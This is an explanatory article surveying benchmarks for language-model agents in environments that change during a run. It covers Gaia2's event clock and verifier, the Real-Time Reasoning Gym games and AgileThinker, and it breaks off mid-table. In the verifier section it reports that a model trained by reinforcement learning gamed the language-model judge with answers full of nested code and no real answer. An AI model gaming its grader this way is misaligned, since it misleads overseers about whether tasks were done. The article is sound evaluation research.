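# Benchmarks for language-model agents in changing environments: fast response, replanning and recovery

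## What changes around an agent while it works, and what must it do about it?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses software tools to pursue a goal. For example, it can buy a plane ticket by searching fares, comparing them and making the booking. Researchers measure how well agents do such work by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. In most older benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. In real use, fares rise, seats sell out and airlines cancel flights while the agent is still working.

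Since late 2025, several research groups have built benchmarks in which the environment changes while the agent works, including Gaia2, Real-Time Reasoning Gym and Timely-Eval. In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that these three reward quick responses but largely don't test whether an agent can drop a failed plan and make another. To judge that objection, we need to be precise about what changes around the agent.

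### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent through tool calling, in which the model writes text in a prescribed format that names an action, and another program carries out the action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *SkVM* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent receives a task, reasons about what to do, issues a tool call, observes the result and reasons again, until it has finished.

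Suppose a user wants the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday, a task similar to an example Hui and colleagues use. The agent calls a fare-search tool and gets a list of flights. It picks the one with the lowest fare and calls a booking tool with the flight number and the passenger's name. Then it reads the confirmation and answers the user.

The harness is the program that carries out these calls. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), its duties include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, how observations come back and when the run may stop. These duties matter more when the environment changes during a run, because the model learns of a change only through the harness. The harness in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) queues notifications and adds them to the model's input just before each new call to the model. If an email arrives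 while the model is generating text, the model doesn't see it until the next step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

### Synchronous and asynchronous environments

The environment is everything the agent's tools can read or alter, which here means the airline's flights, fares and reservations. A synchronous environment changes only when the agent acts. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write its loop as a short algorithm. With the environment in state *s*ₜ, the model produces some reasoning and an action *a*ₜ, with no limit on how long this takes. The environment then moves to its next state, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the transition function *T* determines the next state from the current state and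 the action. The agent could therefore spend an hour reasoning about the Lisbon fares without any of them changing in the meantime.

An asynchronous environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. In the real-time loop of Schneider and colleagues, the environment steps forward at a fixed interval, applying the model's action if one is ready and a null action otherwise. If the interval is long enough, the model always finishes in time and the loop becomes synchronous again. Whether an environment counts as asynchronous therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as the environment's. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) likewise defines an environment as dynamic "for that agent" if it can change while the agent is deliberating.

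The typical error here is reasoning from an outdated observation, which Schneider and colleagues call the "stale state problem". An agent can make this error even when its reasoning is otherwise faultless. For example, it reads a fare of 89 euros, spends forty seconds comparing baggage rules, and submits a booking at a price that is no longer available.

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to measure time. Froger and colleagues let a simulated clock run while the model generates its answer. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures time in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, so that the result does not depend on hardware speed.

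### Deadlines, moving prices, cancelled routes and wrong assumptions

Sometimes the only thing that changes is the time remaining. The airline's sale ends at midnight, and until then fares, seats and tools stay the same. Russell and Norvig call an environment semidynamic when it does not change with time but the agent's score does; their example is chess with a clock. In such an environment, the agent must budget its time. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) measures total time as the time the model spends generating text plus the latency of its tools (the delay between a request and its answer). If each fare search takes fifty seconds and five minutes remain, the agent can make at most six searches however fast it thinks, so it should choose them carefully. Strictly speaking, the end of the sale also changes the environment, but it happens only once and at a time announced in advance.

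Prices may also change during the sale. Other customers buy seats, the cheapest fare class sells out, and a rival flight becomes cheaper. The rules stay the same, so the search tool still returns true fares and the booking tool still books. The plan "search, take the lowest, book" still works if the agent searches again shortly before it pays and books before the fares change again.

Now suppose the airline withdraws its Lisbon–Oslo flight. This is a plan-invalidating change, meaning that the agent's current plan can no longer reach the goal. Retrying the booking faster won't help. The agent has to look for another route, such as a connection through Copenhagen. If the user insisted on a direct flight and no other airline offers one, the agent has to report that the request has become impossible.

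Whether a price change breaks an agent's plan depends on how the plan is written. A higher fare breaks "book flight 212 at 89 euros" but not "book whatever is cheapest at the moment of payment". Hui and colleagues count their own flight example, in which the price changes in the middle of the task, as a broken plan because the agent has to reconsider a choice it has already made. That is defensible, but repeating a search and picking a different result requires less replanning than finding a new way to Oslo. It is therefore useful to know how much of the plan breaks in any benchmark of replanning.

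An agent can also fail when nothing changes during the run, because its plan rested on a wrong assumption from the start. For example, it may not know that a booking tool holds a seat for only fifteen minutes and needs a separate call to confirm the payment. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Successful Strategies Fail* and call it environmental novelty. They take a task that an agent has already solved, find an assumption behind the solution, and change the environment so that the assumption is false but the same goal can still be reached. In one example, an agent expects to save its work in a certain folder, but the folder is read-only. The same change may not affect another agent whose strategy doesn't rely on that folder.

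"Novelty" here refers to the difference between two versions of a task. An agent that meets only the altered version sees its tools return something it didn't expect, but it has less information than an agent that observes a change. After a cancellation, an agent can compare the new list of flights with the old one. But if a booking tool was odd from the start, the agent has no earlier observation to compare, only what it learned in training about how such tools usually behave.

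A change in the environment can break an agent's plan even when the agent has no time limit. For example, a benchmark designer can cancel a flight after the agent's third tool call and then give the agent unlimited time to think. Hui and colleagues use roughly this pattern, with triggers that fire when the state of the environment and the simulated time or place meet a set condition. An environment can also change very fast without ever breaking a plan.

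### Two meanings of "non-stationary"

Papers on these benchmarks often call changing environments non-stationary. The word has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning it comes from, in which a program learns from rewards. The usual model there is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of each next state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard assumption that neither function changes over time.

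A non-stationary environment violates that assumption. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) formalizes this as a series of switches in which the transition function is *P*₀ until time *T*₀, then *P*₁ until *T*₁, and so on, and the rewards switch in the same way. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) also allow the available actions and the way observations arise to change over time.

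The strict meaning thus covers only changes to the rules. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, illustrate it with an agent crossing a frozen lake, which moves in its intended direction with probability θ₁ and otherwise slips. Sliding across the ice changes only the state. If the lake becomes more slippery and the probability falls to θ₂, the rules have changed. For any such change, Keplinger and colleagues ask what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect it, and whether the agent knows the new value. An agent may be told that the ice has changed but not by how much, or it may be told nothing and have to infer both from its slips.

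By this standard, fares that rise as seats sell are stationary as long as the pricing formula stays the same. They would become non-stationary if the formula changed halfway through the sale. The unusual booking tool is also stationary because its rules are constant, even though the agent doesn't know them.

One can treat the cancelled route as a change in the rules, because the booking action no longer leads to a ticket. One can also say that the rules stayed the same and the airline's decision was a part of the state hidden from the agent. Khetarpal and colleagues describe both views and consider them complementary. *Forager* (2026), a testbed for agents that keep learning, takes the hidden-state view. It classes switching rewards as a form of partial observability because the agent cannot see what drives the switches.

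Papers on benchmarks for language-model agents use "non-stationary" more loosely, often meaning only that something changes without the agent causing it. Hui and colleagues, for example, write of "non-stationary conditions" in suites where the environment merely keeps evolving. A good score in a "non-stationary" environment may therefore show only that an agent can handle changes as simple as moving prices. Terminology was already inconsistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) uses "dynamically varying" and "non-stationary" interchangeably to mean that the functions vary with time, whereas Russell and Norvig use "dynamic" for any change while the agent deliberates.

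### Responding in time and replanning

Responsiveness means acting correctly before it is too late. Wen and colleagues ask for judgments that are both timely and logical, so an agent that books the wrong date within a second does not meet their standard. When prices change, the agent mainly needs responsiveness.

When a route is cancelled, an agent needs adaptive replanning, which means noticing that its plan has failed, finding out why, and making another that fits the new conditions. Singh and colleagues ask about similar steps: whether an agent recognizes the changed condition, diagnoses it and revises its strategy. Finally, the agent must check the result.

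A change can be easy to notice, as when the booking tool returns an error, or hard, as when the flight is missing from an updated list that the agent only skims. Hui and colleagues use the term "stale-state execution" for runs in which the agent keeps following its old plan and repeats nearly the same call without checking the environment again.

Diagnosis matters because one error message can have several causes. "Booking failed" might mean a mistyped flight number, a brief outage, a sold-out fare class or a withdrawn route. The agent would then need to correct the number, wait, pay the next fare up or find another route to Oslo, respectively. One query about the flight's status could identify the cause. An agent that mistakes a withdrawn route for an outage will keep retrying until the sale ends.

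When a step fails, the agent usually has to revise more than that step. For example, a connection through Copenhagen may land after midnight when the user asked to arrive on Friday, and the cheapest first leg may not be part of the cheapest whole journey. So the agent has to compare prices again, under the user's original conditions.

The agent then has to check the result. When a booking tool returns "success", it confirms only one call, which may cover only the leg to Copenhagen. The agent still has to look up the reservation and compare it with the request. Hui and colleagues list skipping this step as a recurring way that agents fail.

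The aim of replanning is recovery. Singh and colleagues count any legitimate return to the original goal as recovery, whatever the method. For instance, the agent with the read-only folder may restore its own write access. They include only tasks that remain solvable. Hui and colleagues also include tasks that have become impossible, where the agent should recognize this and tell the user. In the wider sense, recovery includes both returning to the original goal and reporting that it can no longer be reached.

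Replanning uses time the agent may need to respond before a deadline. If a sale ends at midnight, an agent that checks the flight's status, searches for connections and verifies the reservation can diagnose the problem correctly and still buy too late.

### Verifiers and pass@1

The verifier is the program that determines whether a run succeeded, and it sometimes includes a language model. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which should be judged by whether a reservation exists in the database, not by whether it says it booked the flight. Singh and colleagues grade outcomes with deterministic scripts. Hui and colleagues run yes-or-no checks on the final state, and use a language model as judge for the impossible tasks, where success depends partly on what the agent tells the user. Froger and colleagues compare every action that changes the environment with a reference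 set, and also check whether dependent actions happened in the right order and at the right time.

Checking only the final state cannot distinguish an agent that identified the cancellation from one that would have chosen Copenhagen anyway. A timing check can fail a sound new plan for being late.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt. Since a model's output varies from run to run, testers commonly repeat the whole set and average the results. An agent that solves 50, 54 and 52 of 100 tasks in three rounds has a pass@1 of 52 percent. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of *k* attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all *k*. If an agent has a 75 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98 percent, and its chance of succeeding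 all three times is about 42 percent.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a purchase in a closing sale, because the user gets only one attempt. But it does not record why a run failed. An agent that finds the Copenhagen connection but pays ten seconds after midnight scores zero, and so does an agent that spends the whole evening retrying the cancelled flight.

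## How does Gaia2 test an agent while events keep arriving?

Gaia2, which Meta released in September 2025, is a set of 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone, where emails, messages and cancellations can arrive while the agent is working. It grades the changes the agent makes along the way as well as its final answer, whereas its predecessor, GAIA, graded only the final answer to a question.

### Events, notifications and the clock

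Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform for building simulated environments and running agents in them (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025). Each environment is made up of apps, which store their own data and offer tools for using it. The email app, for instance, holds the inbox and has one tool for searching it and another for sending a message. Developers label each tool "read" if it only looks something up and "write" if it changes something, and the grading relies on these labels.

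An event is anything that happens in the environment, such as a tool call by the agent, a request from the user or an email from a friend. The platform logs every event with a timestamp. A scenario consists of a task and its events. The scenario's designer can schedule an event for a fixed time or for some time after another event, such as one minute after the start.

The events form a dependency graph, in which an event can happen only after all the events it depends on. Some events also require a condition to be met. For example, a designer can specify that a cab company cancels a ride only if the agent has booked one. With the same starting data and random seed, the environment behaves the same way each time, so researchers can repeat a test.

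The agent learns about events from the results of its tool calls and from notifications. ARE has three notification levels. At the low level, the agent receives only the user's messages. The medium level, which Gaia2 uses, adds incoming emails and chat messages, cancelled orders and rides, and calendar changes made by other people. The high level adds everything else, including new products in the shop. At any level, the agent can open an app to check for changes. At the medium level, it has to do this if the user wants shoes as soon as they come into stock, because new stock triggers no notification.

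The simulated clock has to count the model's thinking time but not delays caused by faults in the servers that run the model. When Andrews and colleagues tried running scenarios in real time, scores fell, largely because model providers limited how often the agent could send requests. By default, the platform therefore stops the clock when the harness sends the model a request, measures how long the model takes to generate its answer, and then moves the clock forward by that amount. If the model thinks for forty seconds, a message due ten seconds in is at least thirty seconds old when the agent sees it.

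The agent also has tools to read the clock, wait for a set period and wait until the next notification. During a wait, the simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a scenario that covers hours can finish in minutes.

The simulation's clock runs only during a turn, which begins when the agent receives an instruction or an event and ends when it sends the user a message. Gaia2 is therefore asynchronous while the agent is working, but nothing in the environment changes between that message and the next turn.

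### A phone with twelve apps

The simulated phone has twelve apps, which together offer 101 tools. The apps include email, two messaging apps, a calendar, contacts, a shop, a cab service and a site for renting flats. Froger and colleagues use ten versions of the phone, which they call universes, each filled with the data of one invented person, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete.

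Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, wrote most of this content, starting with the contacts so that the emails, chats and calendar entries could refer to them. A universe holds between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, several times the 128,000-token context window a model needed to qualify for the tests. The agent therefore can't count on reading the whole phone and has to search it.

Human annotators wrote 800 of the scenarios, 160 in each of five groups called splits. Each split concentrates on one ability:

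- Execution scenarios need a long series of write actions, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger.
- Search scenarios need many lookups and a single answer, such as the city where most of the user's friends live.
- Ambiguity scenarios contain a gap or contradiction that the agent should report to the user. In one of them, several chats have the same title.
- Adaptability scenarios include an event that requires the agent to revise what it has done.
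- Time scenarios require at least one action at a particular moment.

Froger and colleagues created the other 320 scenarios by making two altered copies of each of 160 original scenarios. In the Noise version, tools fail at random with a probability of 0.1, some tools have changed descriptions or inputs, and about ten irrelevant events, such as spam emails, arrive per minute. In the Agent2Agent version, another agent controls each app, and the main agent has to message it to get anything done. The annotators did not have to write new solutions, because the correct write actions stay the same.

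Noise can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. Of the 160 scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 31.2 percent without noise, 35.0 percent with a little, 23.8 percent at the default level and 8.1 percent at the highest level. Froger and colleagues varied the tool failures and the irrelevant events together, so we can't tell from these results which did more harm.

### A Time scenario: ordering a cab after three minutes

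In one Time scenario, the user is meeting colleagues later in the day. The agent must send each of them a chat message asking who is supposed to order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent must order one itself.

The agent opens the calendar, finds out who is coming and sends the messages. Then it has to wait and remember the second half of the task. A reply would trigger a notification, so the agent doesn't need to keep checking the chat app. If no reply comes, the cab order is due 180 seconds after the messages. The verifier accepts an action from 5 seconds before it is due to 25 seconds after, so the agent must order the cab between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages.

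Thinking time can easily use up this margin. If a model waits for exactly 180 seconds and then reasons for thirty more before ordering, the order goes in at 210 seconds and the run fails. The agent could stop waiting earlier to leave itself time to think, but it would need a fairly good estimate of how long its next step will take. If it finishes thinking too soon, it may order before the 175-second mark and also fail.

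Froger and colleagues required that the agent be able to finish these scenarios within five minutes, a limit that makes them easier to write and evaluate. Annotators must state the timing precisely in the prompt, as in "after exactly 3 minutes". They also add distractor events, which resemble the event the agent is waiting for and are meant to mislead it.

Some Time scenarios require a single delayed action. Others require repeated actions, such as deleting new emails every minute for four minutes, or an action triggered by an event, such as buying running shoes as soon as they are available in the right size and below a certain price.

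When the user wants something done immediately, the annotators set the due time two seconds after the triggering event, because the verifier ignores timing when the delay is one second or less. With the 25 seconds of tolerance, the agent has 27 seconds to react. If the event happens while the model is generating text for an earlier step, the time needed to finish that step counts towards the 27 seconds.

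### An Adaptability scenario: the friend prefers another property

In one Adaptability scenario, the user asks the agent to arrange a property viewing with a friend, Kaida. The user adds in the prompt that Kaida may reply to suggest another property or time. If she does, the agent should switch to the listing she wants and reschedule the viewing.

Every Adaptability scenario follows the same sequence. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent carries it out and reports back. The agent's actions then trigger an event, such as a reply to a message or the cancellation of an order, and the agent adjusts what it did. In Kaida's case, the agent reads her reply, finds the listing she prefers and changes the appointment.

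Her reply comes after the agent's report, so it doesn't interrupt the agent mid-step. The simulation has paused, and the harness resumes the agent with the new message already in its input. The annotation rules for this split include no deadline, so a slow model can adapt as successfully as a fast one.

The harness also runs the verifier when the agent reports back, and it releases Kaida's reply only if everything up to that point was correct. The annotators wrote the reply to follow the right arrangements, and it might make no sense after wrong ones. An agent that gets the first appointment wrong therefore fails before it encounters any change, and it receives the same zero as an agent that makes the appointment correctly and then ignores Kaida's reply. In a separate test set, the solutions are hidden from the harness, so the reply follows any message from the agent to the user.

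Annotators must also state in the prompt what the agent may do if such an event occurs, without listing the steps. This keeps the grading fair, because the verifier accepts only one set of actions. If Kaida proposed another time and the user had not said what to do in that case, the agent might reasonably reschedule, ask the user first or suggest a third time. The rule also makes the task an easier test of replanning, since the user has told the agent what kind of change to expect and how to respond.

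One annotator writes each scenario's prompt and a solution. To catch mistakes, two others then solve it without seeing the existing solutions, and a fourth compares all three solutions and can edit or reject the scenario. Andrews and colleagues then looked at how often models solved each scenario. They suspected that a scenario was too easy if every run solved it, and broken or impossible if none did. This check uncovered several faulty scenarios that the annotators had missed.

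### How the verifier reaches a verdict

For each scenario, the annotators provide a set of "oracle actions", the smallest set of write actions that completes the task. The verifier compares these with the agent's own write actions. It ignores read actions, so an agent can look around as much as it likes. The comparison has four steps:

1. The verifier counts how often the agent used each write tool. If the solution contains three chat messages and one cab order, the agent must have sent exactly three messages and ordered exactly one cab. If the counts differ, the run fails.
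2. It goes through the oracle actions in an order that respects their dependencies and looks for a matching action by the agent. The tool must be the same, and inputs such as the ID of an email must match exactly. For free text, such as the body of a message, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent had already completed everything the matched action depends on. The agent can message the colleagues in any order, but it can't order the cab before messaging them.
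4. If the oracle action has a set delay, the verifier measures how long the agent took after the preceding action and applies the window of 5 seconds before to 25 seconds after.

A run succeeds only if every oracle action has a match. In scenarios with several turns, the verifier repeats the comparison for each turn.

Because the first step counts tool calls, Gaia2 is stricter than a check of the final state. If the agent puts the viewing on the wrong day, then deletes the entry and creates a correct one, the calendar ends up right, but the agent fails because it has used the calendar tools too often. It also fails if it sends a text through the Messages app when the annotators used Chats.

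Froger and colleagues defend this strictness on safety grounds because it separates an agent that was right the first time from one that had to correct itself. The difference matters when a mistake has effects before the agent corrects it, such as an invitation that other people have already received.

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated four of the splits into ten languages, and three linguists then read through agents' runs. The linguists found that counting actions penalized harmless corrections that ended in the right state, which made agents look less capable than they were. This is especially relevant to recovery, because the rule can fail an agent for repairing its own mistake.

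Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs. Its verdicts matched the labels 98 percent of the time. Its precision was 0.99, meaning that 99 percent of the runs it passed should have passed. Its recall was 0.95, meaning that it wrongly failed about 5 percent of the runs that should have passed.

For comparison, a simpler judge, a language model given all of the agent's actions and the grading criteria, agreed with the labels only 72 percent of the time. Nearly half of the runs it passed should have failed.

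The 98 percent figure mainly measures how faithfully the verifier applies Gaia2's rules, so it doesn't settle the dispute about corrections. The labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to reach, so a person applying the same rules would also have failed the agent that fixed its calendar entry.

Caciolai and colleagues also compared the verifier's verdicts with human ones on Gaia2 runs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Kappa was between 0.71 and 0.73 over all the English runs, but at least 0.93 on the runs that the language-model judge had helped to decide. This suggests that most disagreements came from the fixed rules, such as the action count, rather than from the judge's reading of free text.

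An early version of the verifier had a more serious weakness, which appeared when Meta's researchers used it to train a model by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model whenever the verifier passed a run. In Search scenarios, where the final answer is the only write action, the model learned to earn this reward by filling its answer with increasingly complicated code.

In one case, the model had to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent a long message of nested conditions that contained no name, and the language-model judge accepted it. The researchers added a check on the general style of the agent's messages, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

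### The first scores

Froger and colleagues tested every model with the same simple harness, which allows one tool call per step and up to 200 steps per run. Each model attempted every scenario three times, and the scores below are pass@1 percentages averaged over those attempts. "High", "low" and "minimal" indicate how much OpenAI's GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and "Thinking" marks a version of Claude that reasons at greater length.

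| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
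| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The overall score is the equally weighted average of the seven splits. GPT-5 (high) came first overall even though it failed every Time scenario. GPT-4o, an older model that came close to the bottom overall, did better on Time than any version of GPT-5.

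The three GPT-5 settings show the trade-off most clearly. As reasoning increases from minimal to low to high, the Execution score rises from 31.9 to 52.7 to 69.2 percent, while the Time score falls from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0.0 percent.

GPT-5 (high) was very slow for a five-minute scenario. When Andrews and colleagues limited its runs to thirty minutes, its scores fell by about 10 points on Execution and 20 points on Search, so it must have needed more than half an hour for a large share of the tasks it solved.

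The human annotators could complete all the tasks, but they took longer than any of the models, partly because they worked through ARE's own interface, which is clumsier than a real phone.

### What happens without the delay

A low score on the Time split can mean that a model reasons badly about time or that it answers too slowly. To separate the two, Meta's researchers reran the split in "instant" mode, where every action counts as one simulated second, however long the model takes.

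GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. Models that already answered quickly, such as GPT-5 (minimal), gained less. Both modes used the same scenarios and grading rules, so the difference comes from the time the models spend generating text. GPT-5 (high) could work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but it took too long.

It still failed the other two thirds, and its own slowness can't explain those failures. The harness may have made some of those scenarios impossible, because it allows only one tool call per step and a few tasks require several actions within the same short time window.

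Froger and colleagues therefore tried another harness that lets a model make several calls at once, but the scores on Time changed very little. Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1 to 9.5 percent, and GPT-5 (low) fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percent even though its runs were on average 207 seconds shorter. They conclude that the models are the main limit on these scores and the harness is a minor one.

The default mode estimates how an agent would have performed for a user at the time of the test, on the servers then running the model. Faster hardware could raise that score without any change to the model. Instant mode removes this dependence on hardware, but it also doesn't penalize slow thinking, so an agent can deliberate for ten minutes over a cab order without lowering its score.

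### Scores since 2025

The models in the table are now old, and newer results are incomplete. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* relies on scores that developers submit themselves. In June 2026, its newest entry was from September 2025, and GPT-5 (high) still ranked first with 42.1 percent.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) report newer Time scores in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. They tested three models on a subset of 128 scenarios from four splits, using a simple harness of the same type as Meta's. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 21.9 percent of the Time scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash 28.1 percent. These figures are rough because each split has only 32 scenarios, so one scenario is worth about three points, but all three models scored at least two and a half times the best 2025 score of 8.5 percent.

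The same models had no comparable lead over the 2025 leaders elsewhere. On Adaptability they scored 21.9, 28.1 and 37.5 percent, against 42.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. On Execution the best of them scored 50.0 percent, well below GPT-5 (high). The newer models seem to have improved more in speed than in planning.

Feng and colleagues also tested systems in which one model divides a task among several sub-agents. One such system, AutoAgents, sets the division of labour before work begins and does not change it afterwards. It solved none of the Adaptability scenarios with any of the three models.

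In Feng and colleagues' system, a sub-agent can stop partway through and ask for new instructions or different tools. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this raised the Adaptability score from 37.5 to 46.9 percent but left the Time score at 28.1 percent. With Gemini 3 Flash, the larger gain was on Time, which rose from 25.0 to 37.5 percent.

Caciolai and colleagues tested stronger models on the original English scenarios and their translations. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 88.1 percent on Execution, 95.6 percent on Search, 75.6 percent on Adaptability and 71.6 percent on Ambiguity. GPT-5.4 scored 58.8 percent on Adaptability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.2 percent.

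These figures can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores because they are pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and because most of the agents ran in a different harness, OpenClaw. If the three attempts are independent, Claude Opus 4.7's pass@3 of 75.6 percent on Adaptability could correspond to a pass@1 anywhere from about 38 to 76 percent. It would be slightly behind Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking at the low end of that range and far ahead at the high end. Caciolai and colleagues did not include the Time split, so their results don't show whether these stronger models can now meet its deadlines.

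## How does Real-Time Reasoning Gym make thinking cost time?

Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which Wen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a set of three simple video games that keep running while the agent thinks. It measures thinking in tokens, and the game moves on each time the model has had time to generate a fixed number of them. Gaia2 measures thinking in seconds, so its scores depend partly on the servers that run the model.

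### A game that doesn't wait

Most game benchmarks for language models are synchronous, meaning the game waits for the agent to act. In Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the agent can think only up to a limit before each game update. At the limit, the game carries out the agent's action if it has chosen one and a default action otherwise. The default is to keep moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and to stand still in Overcooked.

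Wen and colleagues use four limits: 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens per step. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to choose a move can finish within one step at the 32,000-token limit. At the 8,000-token limit, the game makes two default moves while the model is reasoning, and the answer arrives during the third step, based on a board that is two moves out of date.

An agent gains nothing by finishing early. If it answers after 500 tokens, the game still doesn't update until the 8,000-token limit. The gym penalizes slow thinking only when it makes the agent miss a step, whereas in Gaia2 every second of thinking moves the clock forward.

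The number of tokens can stand in for time because a model generates text one token after another. Wen and colleagues write the time as *T* = *N* × TPOT, where *N* is the number of tokens and TPOT is the time per output token. The model also needs time to read its input, but they treat this as negligible when the output is long.

### Freeway, Snake and Overcooked

In Freeway, the agent has to cross eight lanes of traffic. At each step it can move forward, move back or stay still. If a car hits it, it returns to the start. The game ends when the agent gets across or after 100 steps, and the reward is 100 minus the number of steps.

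In Snake, the agent steers a snake around a walled board with obstacles. Food appears and then disappears after a fixed number of steps. Eating an item earns one point and makes the snake longer, so a greedy agent can trap the snake behind its own body. The agent loses a point if the snake dies within 100 steps.

In Overcooked, the agent shares a kitchen with a second cook, and together they put onions in pots and serve the soup. The agent earns 3 points for picking up a dish, 5 for collecting a cooked soup and 20 for serving it. A script controls the other cook, who chooses at random between taking an onion to a pot and leaving it on a counter, so the agent has to adapt to what its partner does.

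To put the games on one scale, Wen and colleagues rescaled each game's rewards so that the lowest in any run is 0 and the highest is 1. A score of 1 means matching the best run they observed, which may not be perfect play. In Freeway, the best run took 11 steps. An agent that crosses in 20 steps scores 0.90, and one that crosses in 50 scores 0.56. In Overcooked, the best run earned 56 points, equivalent to two complete soups. The scores don't measure whether an agent changed its plan during a run.

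Each game has an easy, a medium and a hard level. In Freeway, the shortest safe crossing gets longer as the difficulty rises, and takes 13 to 16 steps at the medium level. Snake has one obstacle at the easy level and two to five at the medium level. In Overcooked, harder levels have a longer counter in the middle of the kitchen, which the cooks have to walk around.

### Reactive agents, planning agents and AgileThinker

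A reactive agent chooses one action at every step and always stays within the limit. Its main version uses DeepSeek V3, a model that answers without reasoning at length first. A planning agent can think for several steps, then writes a sequence of moves and carries them out. It uses DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker runs both models at once. R1 works on a long plan in a planning thread that continues from one step to the next. V3 runs in a reactive thread that starts near the end of each step and must produce an action before the game updates.

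Suppose a step lasts 8,000 tokens, with the last 2,000 reserved for the reactive thread. R1 reasons about the board as it was when R1 started. After 6,000 tokens, V3 receives the current board and everything R1 has written so far, even if R1's reasoning is unfinished. V3's instructions describe this text as a strategic reference that may no longer fit the situation. V3 picks a move, the game updates, and R1 continues reasoning.

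In earlier systems with a fast and a slow model, the two either worked independently or the fast one had to wait for the slow one to finish. In AgileThinker, the fast model can use a warning from the slow model's reasoning long before the plan is finished.

The split between the threads needs tuning. With only 500 tokens, V3 can't use R1's reasoning and choose a good move. AgileThinker did best with about 5,000 tokens for the reactive thread in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games, roughly the most V3 uses without a limit.

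### What difficulty and time pressure do to the scores

Wen and colleagues ran each agent 32 times in every setting, using eight versions of the game and four samples of the model's output for each. In one series of runs, they kept the limit at 8,000 tokens and varied the difficulty. As difficulty rose from easy to hard, the reactive agent's average score over the three games fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

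The other series kept the difficulty at medium and varied the limit. When the limit dropped from 32,000 to 4,000 tokens per step, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The scores for each game were as follows.

| Game | Agent | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Reactive | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
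| Freeway | Planning | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Freeway | AgileThinker | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Snake | Reactive | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Snake | Planning | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Snake | AgileThinker | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Overcooked | Reactive | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
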